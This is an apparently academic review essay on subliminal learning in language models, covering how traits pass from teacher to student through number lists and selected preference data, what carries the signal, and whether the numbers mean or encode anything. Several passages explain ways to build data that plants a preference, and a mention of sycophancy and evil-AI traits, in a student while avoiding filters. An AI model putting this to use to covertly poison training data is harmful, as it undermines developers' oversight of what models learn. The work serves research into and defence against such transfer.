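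This is likely because those probabilities include one for the word "bear", even where the text is about something else. The connection between that token and bears doesn't depend on one model's weights. The team tested this by using only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position and removing 43 animal-name tokens from training. Transfer from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M almost vanished, while transfer between copies of Pythia-160M fell sharply but didn't disappear.

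A method called logit-linear selection produces data that many models can use without giving them the teacher's probabilities. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start with an existing preference dataset of questions $p$, preferred answers $r^+$ and rejected answers $r^-$. They choose a system prompt $s$, such as "You really love owls", and use a model $M$ to give each entry the score

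$$w = \left[\log \Pr_M(r^+ \mid p, s) - \log \Pr_M(r^- \mid p, s)\right] - \left[\log \Pr_M(r^+ \mid p) - \log \Pr_M(r^- \mid p)\right].$$

The first bracket measures how strongly the model favours the preferred answer with the system prompt, and the second measures this without it. If the preferred answer is twice as probable as the rejected one without the prompt and three times as probable with it, the score is $\log 3 - \log 2 \approx 0.41$. The researchers keep the entries with the highest scores and train a student to favour the preferred answers in them. The student never sees the system prompt, and the researchers remove entries that directly concern the behaviour they want to produce.

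The method relies on an approximation. A model's log-probabilities for whole answers behave roughly as though the system prompt and the question–answer pair were each a vector with about 10,000 entries:

$$\log \Pr_M(r \mid p, s) \approx \langle \phi_M(s), \psi(p, r) \rangle.$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. Adding the owl prompt moves the model by $v = \phi_M(s) - \phi_M(\varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ means no system prompt. Substituting this into the score gives

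$$w \approx \langle v,\; \psi(p, r^+) - \psi(p, r^-) \rangle,$$

so a high-scoring entry is one that pushes the model in the owl direction.

Each entry's push towards owls can be tiny because the pushes add up. Suppose every selected entry pushes the model by 0.02 towards owls and by 1 in a random direction. After 25,000 entries, the pushes towards owls total 500, while the random ones mostly cancel, leaving a total of about $\sqrt{25{,}000} \approx 158$. This is why someone can read the entries one by one, however many they read, and see nothing about owls.

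Syla and Li (2026), in notes on a lecture by one of the method's inventors, explain why the selected data should work for other models. The vector $\phi_M$ depends on the model, but $\psi$ is treated as the same for every model, because the theory assumes that different models represent the same question and answer in roughly the same way. If that is right, entries chosen with one model will push another in a similar direction.

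The results fit this assumption. Aden-Ali and colleagues report that the effects carry over between model families, and Hu's team used the same method to choose the sycophancy and evil-AI data that affected several unrelated students. Feng and colleagues note that ordinary text written by a biased teacher has also passed traits between families despite filtering, probably because faint semantic clues survived.

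In principle, the theory also covers number lists. An owl teacher's numbers are, on average, more probable with the owl prompt than without it, so they too point in the owl direction. If models represented number lists as similarly as they represent English, Llama should learn much more from Qwen's numbers than it does. The weak transfer suggests that $\psi$ is less similar across models for numbers than for English. This is plausible because unrelated models share a knowledge of English but no comparable knowledge of runs of three-digit numbers.

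Even when the same data affects many models, much of the resulting behaviour may come from the student. In one experiment, Aden-Ali and colleagues selected English entries using a prompt that told the model to answer in Spanish, and students trained on those entries began answering in Spanish. The data contained no Spanish, so the students must already have known the language. Training on the data made them more likely to use it, and this happened in models from different families.

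### The training recipe as part of the reader

A student may fail to acquire a preference because of its training rather than its starting weights. This possibility was at issue in a dispute over whether subliminal learning is mainly a side effect of LoRA.

In June 2026, Nief and colleagues reported that subliminal learning in Qwen students rose and then fell as LoRA's rank increased, peaking at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. It disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended heavily on the system prompt. A Qwen student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers under a prompt saying "You are ChatGPT" named wolves 98% of the time with that prompt and about 1% of the time with Qwen's usual one. They concluded that subliminal learning was a fragile artefact of LoRA settings and context.

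Feng's team traced the rise and fall to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Nief and colleagues had used the same rate for every rank, although low ranks need a larger one in the usual LoRA set-up. When Feng's team chose the best rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily up to rank 256.

Their explanation is that a low rank limits how the model can change, which favours simple changes such as a preference for one animal. Other limits should then have the same effect, and they did. A rank-128 student trained on 10,000 lists from a cat-loving teacher almost never named cats. A penalty that kept its weight changes small raised the rate to about 80%, with the same data and rank.

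Repeating the same lists was less effective than adding new ones. High-rank students trained for 40 passes on 10,000 lists still named cats less often than students trained for two passes on 25,800 lists.

These results also weaken some of the evidence that the base model limits which preferences a student can acquire. Cloud's team had found that preferences for kangaroos and leopards did not pass to Qwen2.5-7B students. With a carefully chosen learning rate, Feng's team got the kangaroo preference to transfer strongly at rank 1, so the earlier failure for kangaroos seems to have come from the training settings. Preferences for rabbits and frogs also transferred strongly at rank 1, but a preference for leopards still did not transfer reliably.

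The comparison has a weakness, because Feng and colleagues usually picked the learning rate that produced the most transfer. An engineer who didn't know about the hidden preference would probably pick the rate that gave the best predictions on held-out number lists. When the team chose the rate that way, students still acquired preferences for cats and dolphins, but the effect was weak for owls and dogs at every rank.

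Researchers also disagreed about the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies every weight's gradient by the same learning rate, whereas Adam adjusts the step for each weight separately. Blank and colleagues had argued that transfer needs an optimizer like Adam. Feng's team found that SGD passed on a preference from 100,000 different lists but not from 10,000 lists repeated for the same number of steps, while Adam did pass it on from the repeated lists.

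Transfer requires neither LoRA nor Adam. Tang and colleagues found it in Pythia-160M using full fine-tuning with plain SGD and only 10,000 lists. In the same setting, full fine-tuning with a version of Adam produced no transfer at any of the eight learning rates they tried. The SGD students that picked up the trait also became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, so the method isn't practical.

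Nief and colleagues were therefore wrong to treat the effect as an artefact of LoRA, but right that it depends heavily on how the student is trained. This makes it harder to count how many models can use a signal. A failed transfer from Qwen to Llama is only weak evidence that Llama can't use Qwen's numbers, since a different learning rate or a penalty might have made it work. Tang's team reduced this problem by trying at least 30 student settings for every pair of models, but they couldn't try every possible setting.

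### What would settle the question

The evidence shows that a number list can affect some models that are not copies of the one that wrote it. For preference data in ordinary language, it is now reasonable shorthand to say that the trait is in the data, at least for the effect of selecting the data. For number lists, that description still leaves out the most important condition, which is that the student's weights should be very close to the teacher's.

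The weak transfer between unrelated models has two possible explanations. Those models may respond to the same signal as the teacher's copies, but less efficiently. Or they may pick up a small part of the signal that happens to work in many models, while the rest affects only models related to the teacher. If the first explanation is right, as the data view requires, more data should narrow the gap. Feng and colleagues saw about the same gap between Qwen and Llama with 200,000 lists as with a million. This counts slightly against the data view, but it comes from one pair of models and very few runs.

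A decisive experiment would use teachers from several model families, with many different favourite animals among them, and train many unrelated students on the same files of the teachers' number lists. Researchers would choose the students for how well they continue number lists, without regard to what they say about animals. They would choose each student's training settings using some animals and test it on others, so that nobody could adjust the settings to get the expected answer. Each student would have a control trained on a neutral model's numbers. The researchers would also increase the size of the files from 10,000 lists to many millions.

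If unrelated students eventually named the teacher's animal as often as the teacher's own copies did, the data view would be right about number lists as well. If they levelled off at a few percent while the copies reached 80%, most of the effect would depend on the pairing of teacher and student. The strongest evidence for the model view would be the same file reliably giving different students different favourite animals, which nobody has yet reported.

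## Which features of the numbers carry the preference

If the owl preference is in the numbers, we should be able to identify which of their features matter. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) defines a carrier as whatever part an experimenter can remove, replace or neutralize to stop transfer while leaving the model's intended behaviour intact. Passing this test shows that transfer depends on that part, but not that the part stores the trait.

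### Numbers linked to an animal

In 2025, Zur and colleagues proposed that a language model links certain numbers to certain animals, and called the link token entanglement. In their example, which Nief and colleagues repeat, the model links "owl" to 087.

The proposed reason lies in the model's last step. By then the model has summarized the text so far in a vector $h$. It also has one fixed output vector $u_t$ for every token $t$ in its vocabulary, and it scores each token by the inner product $u_t^\top h$. A higher score means a higher probability. Suppose the owl prompt moves $h$ a small distance $\varepsilon$ along the output vector for "owl". The score of a number $n$ then changes by

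$$u_n^\top (h + \varepsilon\, u_{\text{owl}}) - u_n^\top h = \varepsilon\, u_n^\top u_{\text{owl}}.$$

If the vectors for "owl" and 087 have a positive inner product, a teacher model that favors owls will write 087 slightly more often. The inner product is symmetric, so training that moves $h$ towards the vector for 087 also raises the score of "owl".

A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, while $h$ has only a few thousand entries, so the output vectors can't all be at right angles and some must overlap. This alone wouldn't explain a strong link between "owl" and 087, because even random vectors of that length barely overlap. Such a link would have to come from where training happened to put the two vectors.

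Zur and colleagues found that a number can affect a model's preferences without any training. When they told Qwen in its system prompt that it loved the number 23, its probability of naming cats rose from 1% to 90%. It is unclear whether output vectors cause this, since Qwen writes numbers digit by digit and so has no single vector for 23.

Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, tested whether, when a prompt about loving an animal makes a number more likely, a prompt about loving that number also makes the animal's name more likely. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has single tokens for numbers of up to three digits, the two effects had an average correlation of 0.11 across 18 animals. In two small Qwen models, the average correlation was about −0.05. The overlap between output vectors predicted a number's effect on the animal only weakly in Llama, with a correlation of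 0.19 in the 8B model and 0.11 in the 70B model. The Llama and Qwen families differ in more than how they split numbers into tokens, so the comparison doesn't show that splitting removes the link.

Weak links could still add up over a large dataset, so a better test is to train without them. Schrodi and colleagues did this in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*. Blank and colleagues report that the preference still transferred when the student trained only on tokens that were not entangled with the animal. Number lists can therefore pass on a preference without entanglement.

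Overlap between tokens' output vectors can carry other traits, though. Madl trained students on a teacher's outputs but left one token, such as a company's name, out of the loss. The students' average probability for that token still rose about 2,500-fold, to 0.40. When Madl edited the token's output vector in one model so that it no longer overlapped with its neighbours, the increase almost disappeared. Random edits of the same size did not have this effect. But the neighbours were often words with related meanings, which a filter for number lists would have removed.

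### Positions where teachers would differ

Schrodi and colleagues proposed a different carrier, which they call divergence tokens. These are the tokens in the owl teacher's lists at positions where the base model, given the list up to that point, would write something different depending on whether its prompt was about owls, cats or dogs. At most positions it would write the same token under all three prompts. At a few, it might write a 5 under the owl prompt and a 7 under the cat prompt.

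According to Nief and colleagues, transfer disappears when the student doesn't train on these tokens. The tokens therefore pass Madl's test for a carrier, at least in the models that Schrodi's team studied.

How a teacher samples its numbers affects what these positions reveal. Nief and colleagues found that a cat-loving teacher's numbers passed on its preference best when it always wrote the most probable token, while an eagle-loving teacher's did so best with more random sampling. They suggest that some teachers put most of their probability on one digit where they diverge, so the digit that reflects the preference appears every time. Other teachers may spread their probability over several digits, and always taking the most probable one hides this.

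The digit 5 is a divergence token only in a particular place, for a particular base model, and in comparison with particular other teachers. Finding divergence tokens also doesn't explain how the signal gets from the teacher into the student. Blank and colleagues make this objection to both entanglement and divergence tokens, and their steering vectors are meant to provide the missing explanation.

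### Order or frequency

Another approach is to shuffle the numbers and measure how much of the effect remains. Cloud's team randomly moved whole numbers between replies written by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher, and Schrodi's team did the same with Qwen and Gemma. Shuffling leaves the same numbers in the file, each appearing as often as before, but removes their order and the match between each reply and its request. Transfer fell sharply in all three models, and both teams concluded that the signal lay in the sequences rather than in particular numbers.

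In October 2026, Tang and colleagues got a different result with smaller models that had not been trained to follow instructions. They counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's 10,000 replies. They then replaced every number in the unbiased base model's replies with a random draw from those counts. Each number in the new file was independent of the request and of the numbers around it, so the file's only information from the teacher was how often each number had come first.

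Let $p_R$ be a student's probability of naming the animal after training on the teacher's real replies, $p_S$ the probability after training on the synthetic ones, and $p_C$ the probability for a control student. The share of transfer that survives is

$$\frac{p_S - p_C}{p_R - p_C}.$$

For dogs in Pythia-160M the three probabilities were 73.0%, 45.9% and 1.1%, so 62% of the transfer survived.

| Change to the numbers | What it preserves | What it destroys | Transfer afterwards |
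|---|---|---|---|
| Move them at random between replies | How often each number occurs | Order, and the match with the request | Much weaker in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma |
| Draw each one independently from the teacher's first-number counts | How often the teacher starts with each number | Order, the match with the request, and the length of replies | 40–92% survives in Pythia, 5–36% in OLMo |
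| Do the same after swapping the counts among numbers with equally many digits | How uneven the counts are | Which numbers are common | Close to the control in five of six Pythia tests |

The last row shows that whether a student starts to prefer dogs depends on which numbers the teacher produces more often, not just on some numbers being more common than others.

The two kinds of test seem to conflict. Independent draws keep less of the teacher's data than shuffling does, so that difference can't explain why more transfer survived in Pythia. The teachers may be part of the reason. Those in the main Pythia test wrote barely more than one number per reply, probably because their fine-tuning had taught them to stop early, and a single number has no order to lose. The synthetic replies had about ten numbers, so the student saw about ten draws for each number the teacher had written. When Tang's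 team cut the synthetic replies to one number, the share of transfer that survived for dogs fell from 62% to 29%. For twelve other teachers, whose replies averaged between 1.5 and 5 numbers, only 11% survived even with the longer synthetic replies.

When Pythia teachers write longer lists, the results look more like the earlier ones. But short replies can't be the whole explanation, because the strong OLMo teachers also wrote mostly single numbers, and the frequencies of those numbers preserved little of the preference. A single number can still depend on the request, and in OLMo that dependence may have carried much of the preference.

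Tang's team also paired teachers and students from eight stages of Pythia's pretraining. The surviving share ranged from 28% to 129% depending on the teacher's stage (it can exceed 100% because the synthetic replies are longer). It varied much less with the student's stage, from 76% to 92% for students from step 95,000 onward. So within this one pretraining run, how much of the preference the frequencies carry depends mainly on which model wrote the numbers. This supports the data view, because it means the form of the signal is mostly a property of the file.

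### A judge that writes no numbers

In all of these experiments, a biased teacher wrote the original numbers. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues had an unbiased copy of Qwen2.5-7B write them instead, producing five lists for each request. A second copy acted as the judge. The researchers measured how much the judge's probability for each list rose when the judge was prompted to love cats, then marked the list with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected.

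They trained the neutral copy on up to 30,000 of these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. They also trained a second student with the marks reversed and a control student with marks from a judge that had no favourite animal. All the students then chose a favourite from five animals in multiple-choice questions.

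| Judge's favourite | Change with normal marks | Change with reversed marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.5 | −7.9 |
| Lion | +9.5 | −3.7 |
| Panda | +0.3 | −1.1 |

These are changes in the students' preference score for the animal, relative to the control. For cats and lions, the marks clearly shifted the scores in opposite directions, while the effect for pandas was very small.

Magistrali and colleagues describe each label as a single bit. The judge has more influence than that, because picking the best and worst of five lists has 20 possible outcomes, or about 4.3 bits. But comparing normal and reversed marks does isolate the single bit. Both students trained on the same pairs of lists and only the marks differed, so the difference between the students can't come from the lists alone. Long and Paulo's masked random numbers are a similar case, in which the choice of what to train on creates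 the preference.

The method depended on reading the judge's probabilities for every list. Judges ordinarily just choose an answer, and the results were weaker and inconsistent when the team used such choices instead. When the judge had only a prompt about loving cats, the student trained on its choices showed a weaker preference for cats on every question than the student trained on the reversed choices. A judge fine-tuned to have the bias worked better for lions and pandas, but not for cats.

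### How much a single list contributes

In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how much the owl prompt raises the log-probability of individual lists compared with neutral prompts. This preference gap is positive on average for an owl teacher's lists, but it can be negative for a single list. Taken alone, such a list would be evidence that the model that wrote it did not have the owl prompt.

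The team took 1,000 lists, trained a student for one step on each, and measured how far that step moved it in the owl direction. The correlation between this movement and the list's gap was only 0.09 in Qwen and 0.05 in Llama. They then sorted lists into ten groups by gap and trained a separate student on each group for 200 steps. The correlation between a group's average gap and its student's movement was 0.84 in Qwen and 0.81 in Llama.

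Part of this increase occurs because averaging over a group removes noise, but small effects also add up during training, as they do with selected preference data. The correlation for single lists rose and fell during training, so a list's effect depends partly on what the student has already learned from the others.

A larger gap didn't always mean more transfer, either. When the team trained students on six groups of 10,000 lists, owl transfer in Qwen dropped sharply from the groups with the largest gaps to those with the smallest. In Llama, transfer was higher only in the group with the largest gaps.

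The carrier can therefore be a statistical property of a whole dataset that no single line has. Number frequencies are the plainest example.

Anyone can count the numbers in a file and compare the totals with those of a neutral file without using a language model. The totals would show that the files differ, but not that one author loved dogs. Zur and colleagues could often identify the animal behind a dataset by counting its entangled numbers, but they had first used the model to learn which numbers to count. Finding divergence tokens and preference gaps also requires a model, because someone has to compare its predictions on the file under different prompts.

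## Whether the numbers mean anything

Researchers usually describe carrier data as semantically unrelated to the trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026) use that phrase in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), which reports animal preferences passing to students through eight new kinds of task, uses the phrase "no semantic connection to the trait". In practice, these phrases mean that the people and models who searched the data found no reference to the trait. Blank and colleagues filtered out "any surface-level reference to the trait". Cloud's team also had other language models look for the trait, and they didn't find it. The result of such a search depends on what the judges know. For example, a judge who had never heard that cats have nine lives might pass a list full of nines as unrelated to cats.

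In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe call a change in the numbers "semantic" if it comes from an association that the model learned from its training text, and "non-semantic" if it comes from an accident of the weights, such as their random initialization. For example, the change is semantic if a cat-loving model writes more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. A slight excess of nines could therefore be semantic even though every judge called the list unrelated to cats.

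Neither usage settles whether the numbers mean anything. The test is still whether they could misrepresent something. Many philosophers think any representation must be able to do this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004). For instance, a belief that today is sunny must be false if the day is dull.

A selection of Long and Paulo's random numbers made a Llama student favour elephants, even though no elephant-loving model wrote them. If an owl-loving teacher's numbers mean "my author loves owls", these numbers should mean "my author loves elephants", which is false.

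### Measles and bus bells

In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) distinguishes two senses of "mean". In the natural sense, spots mean measles only if the patient has measles. In the nonnatural sense, three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full, even if the conductor is mistaken and it isn't.

The owl numbers have natural meaning, in Grice's sense. The owl prompt changes which numbers the teacher tends to write, so a large file of them is a sign of the prompt, much as spots are a sign of measles. Hadley and Gultepe found that students trained on a steered teacher's numbers came to imitate the steering vector, while students of prompted teachers did not. The numbers therefore also indicate how the researchers gave the teacher its preference. In one of Grice's examples, the spots mean nothing to him but mean measles to the doctor, so natural meaning can differ between readers.

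Natural meaning can't be false, however. There was no elephant-loving author, so Long and Paulo's numbers are at worst misleading. They don't naturally mean that there was one, just as spots drawn in red ink don't mean measles.

The numbers could be a false statement only if they had nonnatural meaning. Grice considers a theory by the philosopher C. L. Stevenson that seems to fit the numbers well. Roughly, a sign means something if an attitude in the speaker tends to produce the sign and the sign tends to produce an attitude in the audience. A liking for owls produces the owl numbers, which in turn produce a liking for owls. Stevenson adds that these tendencies must depend on conditioning that accompanies the sign's use in communication. Grice replies that this condition is either too weak or circular. People have learned to conclude that a man putting on a tail coat is going to a dance,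 but he doesn't tell anyone that he is going by putting it on.

On Grice's own account, for something to have nonnatural meaning, the speaker must intend it to affect an audience, and must intend this to happen partly because the audience recognizes the intention. Suppose you show Mr. X a photograph of Mr. Y being too familiar with Mrs. X. The photograph will make him suspicious whatever he thinks you intend, and would even if you had left it in his room by accident. A drawing of the same scene will make him suspicious only if he thinks you are telling him something, so the drawing has nonnatural meaning and the photograph does not.

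The owl teacher arguably has a suitable intention. Hadley and Gultepe's version of the prompt tells it to "imbue" its answers with its love of owls, and perhaps it tries to do this even when it writes numbers. But the student doesn't have to recognize any such intention, since training would change its weights in the same way if the same file had come from a random number generator.

Deliberately planting owl numbers wouldn't give them nonnatural meaning either. Grice imagines leaving another man's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that a detective will suspect its owner. The handkerchief has its intended effect without meaning that the man is guilty.

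Grice also requires the audience's recognition of the speaker's intention to be a reason for its response, not merely a cause. He imagines a person who blushes whenever that person recognizes a certain grunt as a request to blush. The grunt still doesn't mean anything, because the person can't control the blushing. A student model's response to the numbers is even further from understanding, because the student doesn't recognize a request at all.

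### Information without content

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) sets meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem" of reproducing at one place a message selected at another. That problem depends on which other messages the sender could have selected. Weaver, in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*, adds that a message full of meaning and pure nonsense can be equivalent in information. So the 4.1 bits needed to pick one of 17 animals don't show whether the numbers mean anything.

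Isaac (2018) disagrees with this usual reading and argues that standard information theory contains an adequate theory of content. But the content he has in mind is natural meaning, so the owl numbers would again have the same kind of meaning as the measles spots.

Shannon also made imitation English. He picked letters independently, using their frequencies in real English, and got strings such as "OCRO HLI RGWR". Tang and colleagues did the same with numbers, drawing each one independently according to how often a dog-loving teacher had produced it. Doing this to an English message would destroy it, because its meaning depends on how the letters are arranged. Yet in Pythia-160M most of the transfer of the preference for dogs remained, so at least in that model, much of what the student picked up did not depend on how the numbers were arranged.

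### A signal outside any game

In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis showed how signals could acquire meaning between two players who share no language. A sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act, and both players gain if the act suits the state. The signals initially mean nothing, and the players would do equally well if they swapped two of them throughout. They acquire meaning when the two strategies fit together and neither player could do better by changing alone. In *Signals* (2008), Skyrms replaces Lewis's rational players with evolution or trial-and-error learning, so the account can cover monkeys and bacteria.

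Skyrms identifies a signal's informational content with the way it changes probabilities. For a signal $M$ and possible states $S_1, S_2, \ldots$, the content is the list of values

$$\log_2 \frac{P(S_i \mid M)}{P(S_i)}.$$

Suppose a teacher is equally likely to have any of 17 favourite animals, and a file of its numbers raises the probability that its favourite is the owl to 90%. The entry for owls is then $\log_2(0.9 \times 17) \approx 3.9$, and if the other 16 animals share the remaining 10% equally, each of their entries is about −3.2. So the file has informational content about the teacher. It also has content about the student, since Skyrms counts information about what the receiver will do.

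The number lists have content, but not the propositional kind that a sentence expresses. For Skyrms, a signal has propositional content only if it reduces the probability of some state to zero. The lists never do this if the teacher samples at temperature 1, because every teacher then has some chance of writing any list.

Birch shows in *Propositional content in signalling systems* that even when a signal has such content, Skyrms's definition never allows it to be false. For example, because the probabilities are frequencies, an alarm call can rule out the absence of a leopard only if monkeys never make the call when there is no leopard. But the call would be false only if a monkey did make it when there was no leopard.

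Birch's solution is to ask what the signal would indicate at the nearest separating equilibrium, a stable arrangement in which each state of the world has its own signal. A vervet monkey's leopard call can then be false when a cheetah prompted it. This solution requires senders and receivers that change their behaviour according to how well that behaviour works. In the owl experiment, the teacher gains nothing if the student names owls, and nobody adjusts how the teacher writes numbers to make the student name them. The two models match because they are copies of one model, not because matching led to better results. So there is no equilibrium that could determine what the numbers should indicate.

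*Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) distinguishes informational content from functional content. A signal has informational content even if the receiver always responds in the worst possible way, but it has functional content only if a selection process keeps the sender and receiver behaving as they do. By this standard, the owl numbers have informational content but no functional content.

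The numbers could come to mean something in a different experiment. Suppose an engineer trained a teacher and a student together and rewarded both whenever the student named the animal in the teacher's prompt. Skyrms mentions a proof that, in the simplest game of this kind, basic reinforcement learners develop a working signalling system with probability one. If the two models developed such a system, a certain list of numbers could come to mean owls. If a teacher with a cat prompt then wrote that list by mistake, it would be sending a false signal.

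### What training is for

The philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that a signal's content depends on how its receiver, or consumer, uses it. When a vervet monkey sees a snake and makes a particular call, other monkeys run for cover. Shea and colleagues explain that, on this view, the call means "Snake!" because running for cover has been useful when there was a snake. The call keeps that meaning even if most calls are false alarms, because the function of a response is what evolution or learning selected it for, and a response can have a function without always fulfilling it.

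In Millikan's terms, the consumer of the number lists is the training procedure applied to the student. Engineers use this procedure because it makes a model better at predicting the text it trains on, and it does that properly only if the lists are a fair sample of the teacher's replies. So if the numbers have content on Millikan's view, it is probably something like "this is how the teacher continues this list". That could be false, for instance if someone had swapped in another model's replies. This content is about how the teacher writes numbers. The student's liking for owls is a side effect of the training, as the sound of a heartbeat is a side effect of pumping blood.

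The numbers don't inherit a function from the teacher. According to Millikan (1989), an item can have a derived function if it comes from a device that has a function and normally performs it by producing items of that kind. The prompt arguably gives the teacher the function of expressing a love of owls. But a model normally does this by talking about owls, and a list of numbers doesn't express that love to anyone.

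There is a stronger case that Long and Paulo's elephant numbers have a function, since the researchers selected them for their effect on Llama. But the numbers can have this effect without an elephant-loving author, and their success doesn't depend on any other fact that they could misrepresent. They are more like a command than a report, because a command can fail but can't be false. So none of these accounts makes the numbers a false statement about their author.

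### Related preferences and related numbers

A map represents a town partly because places close together in the town are close together on the map. The numbers would similarly mirror relations between colours if an emerald-loving teacher's numbers were more like a green-loving teacher's than a red-loving teacher's.

Zhao and Zhong looked for such relations among 30 colours, 30 cities, 30 animals and 30 trees. For each teacher trait $z$, they trained a student and measured how much the training changed the probability of every possible answer $z'$:

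$$\mathrm{SL}(z, z') = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \frac{p_{\text{after}}(z' \mid q)}{p_{\text{before}}(z' \mid q)}\right],$$

where $q$ is a question such as "What's your favorite color?" The emerald teacher's numbers raised the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". The researchers then sorted the colours, cities and animals into groups, such as reds or animals of related kinds, and adjusted for teachers and answers with unusually large effects overall. Transfer between different traits was stronger within groups than between them in all 30 combinations of model, trait category, carrier and training method that they tested.

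In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. After one student trained on numbers from a teacher that loved vermilion, its probability of naming red was typically more than 50,000 times the control's, while its probability of naming vermilion was less than 20% above the control's. Naming red would count as misreading the numbers only if the student was supposed to choose vermilion, and nothing in the set-up gives it that task.

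These clusters might come entirely from the student. Training that pushes a model towards emerald could also raise "green" because the model already represents the two colours in similar ways. So the researchers also compared the teachers' outputs directly. They calculated how much each prompt raised or lowered the probability of each carrier item, such as a number from 00 to 99, and then how similar these changes were for each pair of prompts. In twelve Qwen settings, this similarity correlated with transfer at 0.28 to 0.72. Those figures include each trait's comparison with itself, which could inflate them. Without those comparisons, the correlation for colours still reached 0.50 by the end of training. Prompts that led to transfer between related traits therefore tended to change the numbers in similar ways.

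Hadley and Gultepe proposed that a teacher acts almost like a random network when it writes numbers, so a prompt about owls changes the numbers through accidental connections that have nothing to do with owls. If so, there are "no guarantees" that prompts about tigers and lions will produce similar data. For their main evidence, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. If the signal depended on learned associations, the noise should have weakened it. Instead, the student's change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. Because the teacher and student had the same noise, the test can't show whether the noise strengthened the signal in the numbers or made the student easier to influence.

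The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because accidental connections can preserve similarity. Suppose two prompts change a teacher's internal state by $d_1$ and $d_2$. Let $A$ be a table with $m$ rows of independent random values, each with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, that turns these changes into changes in the scores of $m$ numbers. On average,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Ad_1)^\top (Ad_2)\right] = m\sigma^2\, d_1^\top d_2.$$

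If the two prompts have similar effects inside the model, they tend to have similar effects on the numbers, even though every value in $A$ is arbitrary. Emerald and green could therefore produce similar files even if the model has learned no association between colours and numbers.

The two teams disagree about Hadley and Gultepe's stronger claim that the path from prompt to data doesn't preserve semantic structure. This could be true of a deep random network that sends similar inputs to very different outputs. But Hadley and Gultepe didn't compare the data from similar prompts. Zhao and Zhong did, and their comparison counts against the claim, at least for Qwen. They made no direct comparison for Gemma or Llama, although they found clusters of transfer in Llama-3.1-8B, which both teams used.

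The clusters still don't give the numbers meaning. When Zhao and Zhong replaced the numbers with 100 randomly chosen tokens, much the same groups influenced one another. The correlation between the pattern for numbers and the pattern for random tokens was 0.76 for cities, 0.96 for animals and 0.77 for colours. So the pattern seems to come from how Qwen represents cities, animals and colours, whatever the teacher writes.

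### Lists in the prompt

Cloud's team also tried putting examples of the numbers in a model's context, the text it can refer to while it answers, instead of training the model on them. Hadley and Gultepe report that even hundreds or thousands of examples did not enable the model to identify the teacher's preference. The model didn't acquire the preference this way, although training on similar lists does pass it on.

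A model can use a sentence about loving owls as soon as it appears in the model's context, which is how the teacher got its preference. The numbers can give the student that preference only if training changes the student's weights, which is a reason not to call the process reading.

Training pushes the student towards the teacher's choices, and a model that only has the lists in its context gets no such push. That model could in principle infer the preference from the lists, but evidently it doesn't.

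Hadley and Gultepe found a similar contrast inside the models, between activations and gradients. They ran an untrained model on 512 lists from a steered teacher and 512 from a neutral one. The difference in its average activations showed no sign of the animal. The gradients, which show what training would correct, lined up with the teacher's steering vector, clearly in Gemma and more weakly in Llama. Neither method worked on data from prompted teachers. Wang and colleagues predicted some preferences from activations on other datasets, so the contrast may not apply to all carrier data.

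Dubiński and colleagues found that examples in context also worked less well than training when the trait was a skill. They showed the base model up to 128 examples of their random network's inputs and outputs. Its answers were less accurate than always guessing the average output, whereas the student trained on unrelated text did better. This is a looser comparison, because the examples came from the task itself rather than the carrier data.

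"Understanding" is an even less suitable word than "reading". Nief and colleagues showed that a student's preference can fade when its system prompt changes, for example from naming it Qwen to naming it ChatGPT. A person who understood why owls are wonderful wouldn't usually forget it when called by a different name.

Hu and colleagues' method comes closer to reading, because it ends with a model describing in words what it has extracted from the numbers, and that description can be false. For example, the cat prompt that LARGO recovered from an owl teacher's numbers wrongly described the teacher, though the numbers themselves contained no statement about it.

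## Whether this is encoding or steganography

Even if the numbers contain no statement about owls, they might encode the preference, and researchers often write as though they do. Morgulis and Hewitt subtitled their paper "Stronger Encoding of Hidden Signals". Hu and colleagues describe the trait as "encoded in the data even when subliminal learning fails to occur".

A code consists of a mapping $c$ from messages to signals and a decoding rule $d$ that recovers each message $m$ from its signal:

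$$d(c(m)) = m.$$

If the signals are noisy, the rule only has to work almost every time. Two prisoners might agree, for example, that a sentence with an even number of words stands for 0 and one with an odd number stands for 1. "I miss you terribly" has four words, so it stands for 0, and anyone who knows the rule can decode it.

### Whether the teacher and student have a code

The teacher does provide a mapping, because each system prompt changes the probabilities of the number lists in its own way. Choosing the prompt that makes the file most probable reverses the mapping. Under the ideal conditions of Hu and colleagues' theorem, this rule always finds the right prompt. Prompts and number files therefore form a code in a purely mathematical sense.

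But if every field on a farm has its own kind of mud, a geologist can also work out from your boots where you have been, and nobody would say that the boots encode the field. The prisoners chose their rule so that one of them could reverse what the other had done, and they could just as well have let even sentences stand for 1. Qwen's mapping from prompts to numbers follows from its weights and was not chosen by anyone, so nobody could make the owl numbers stand for cats without changing the model.

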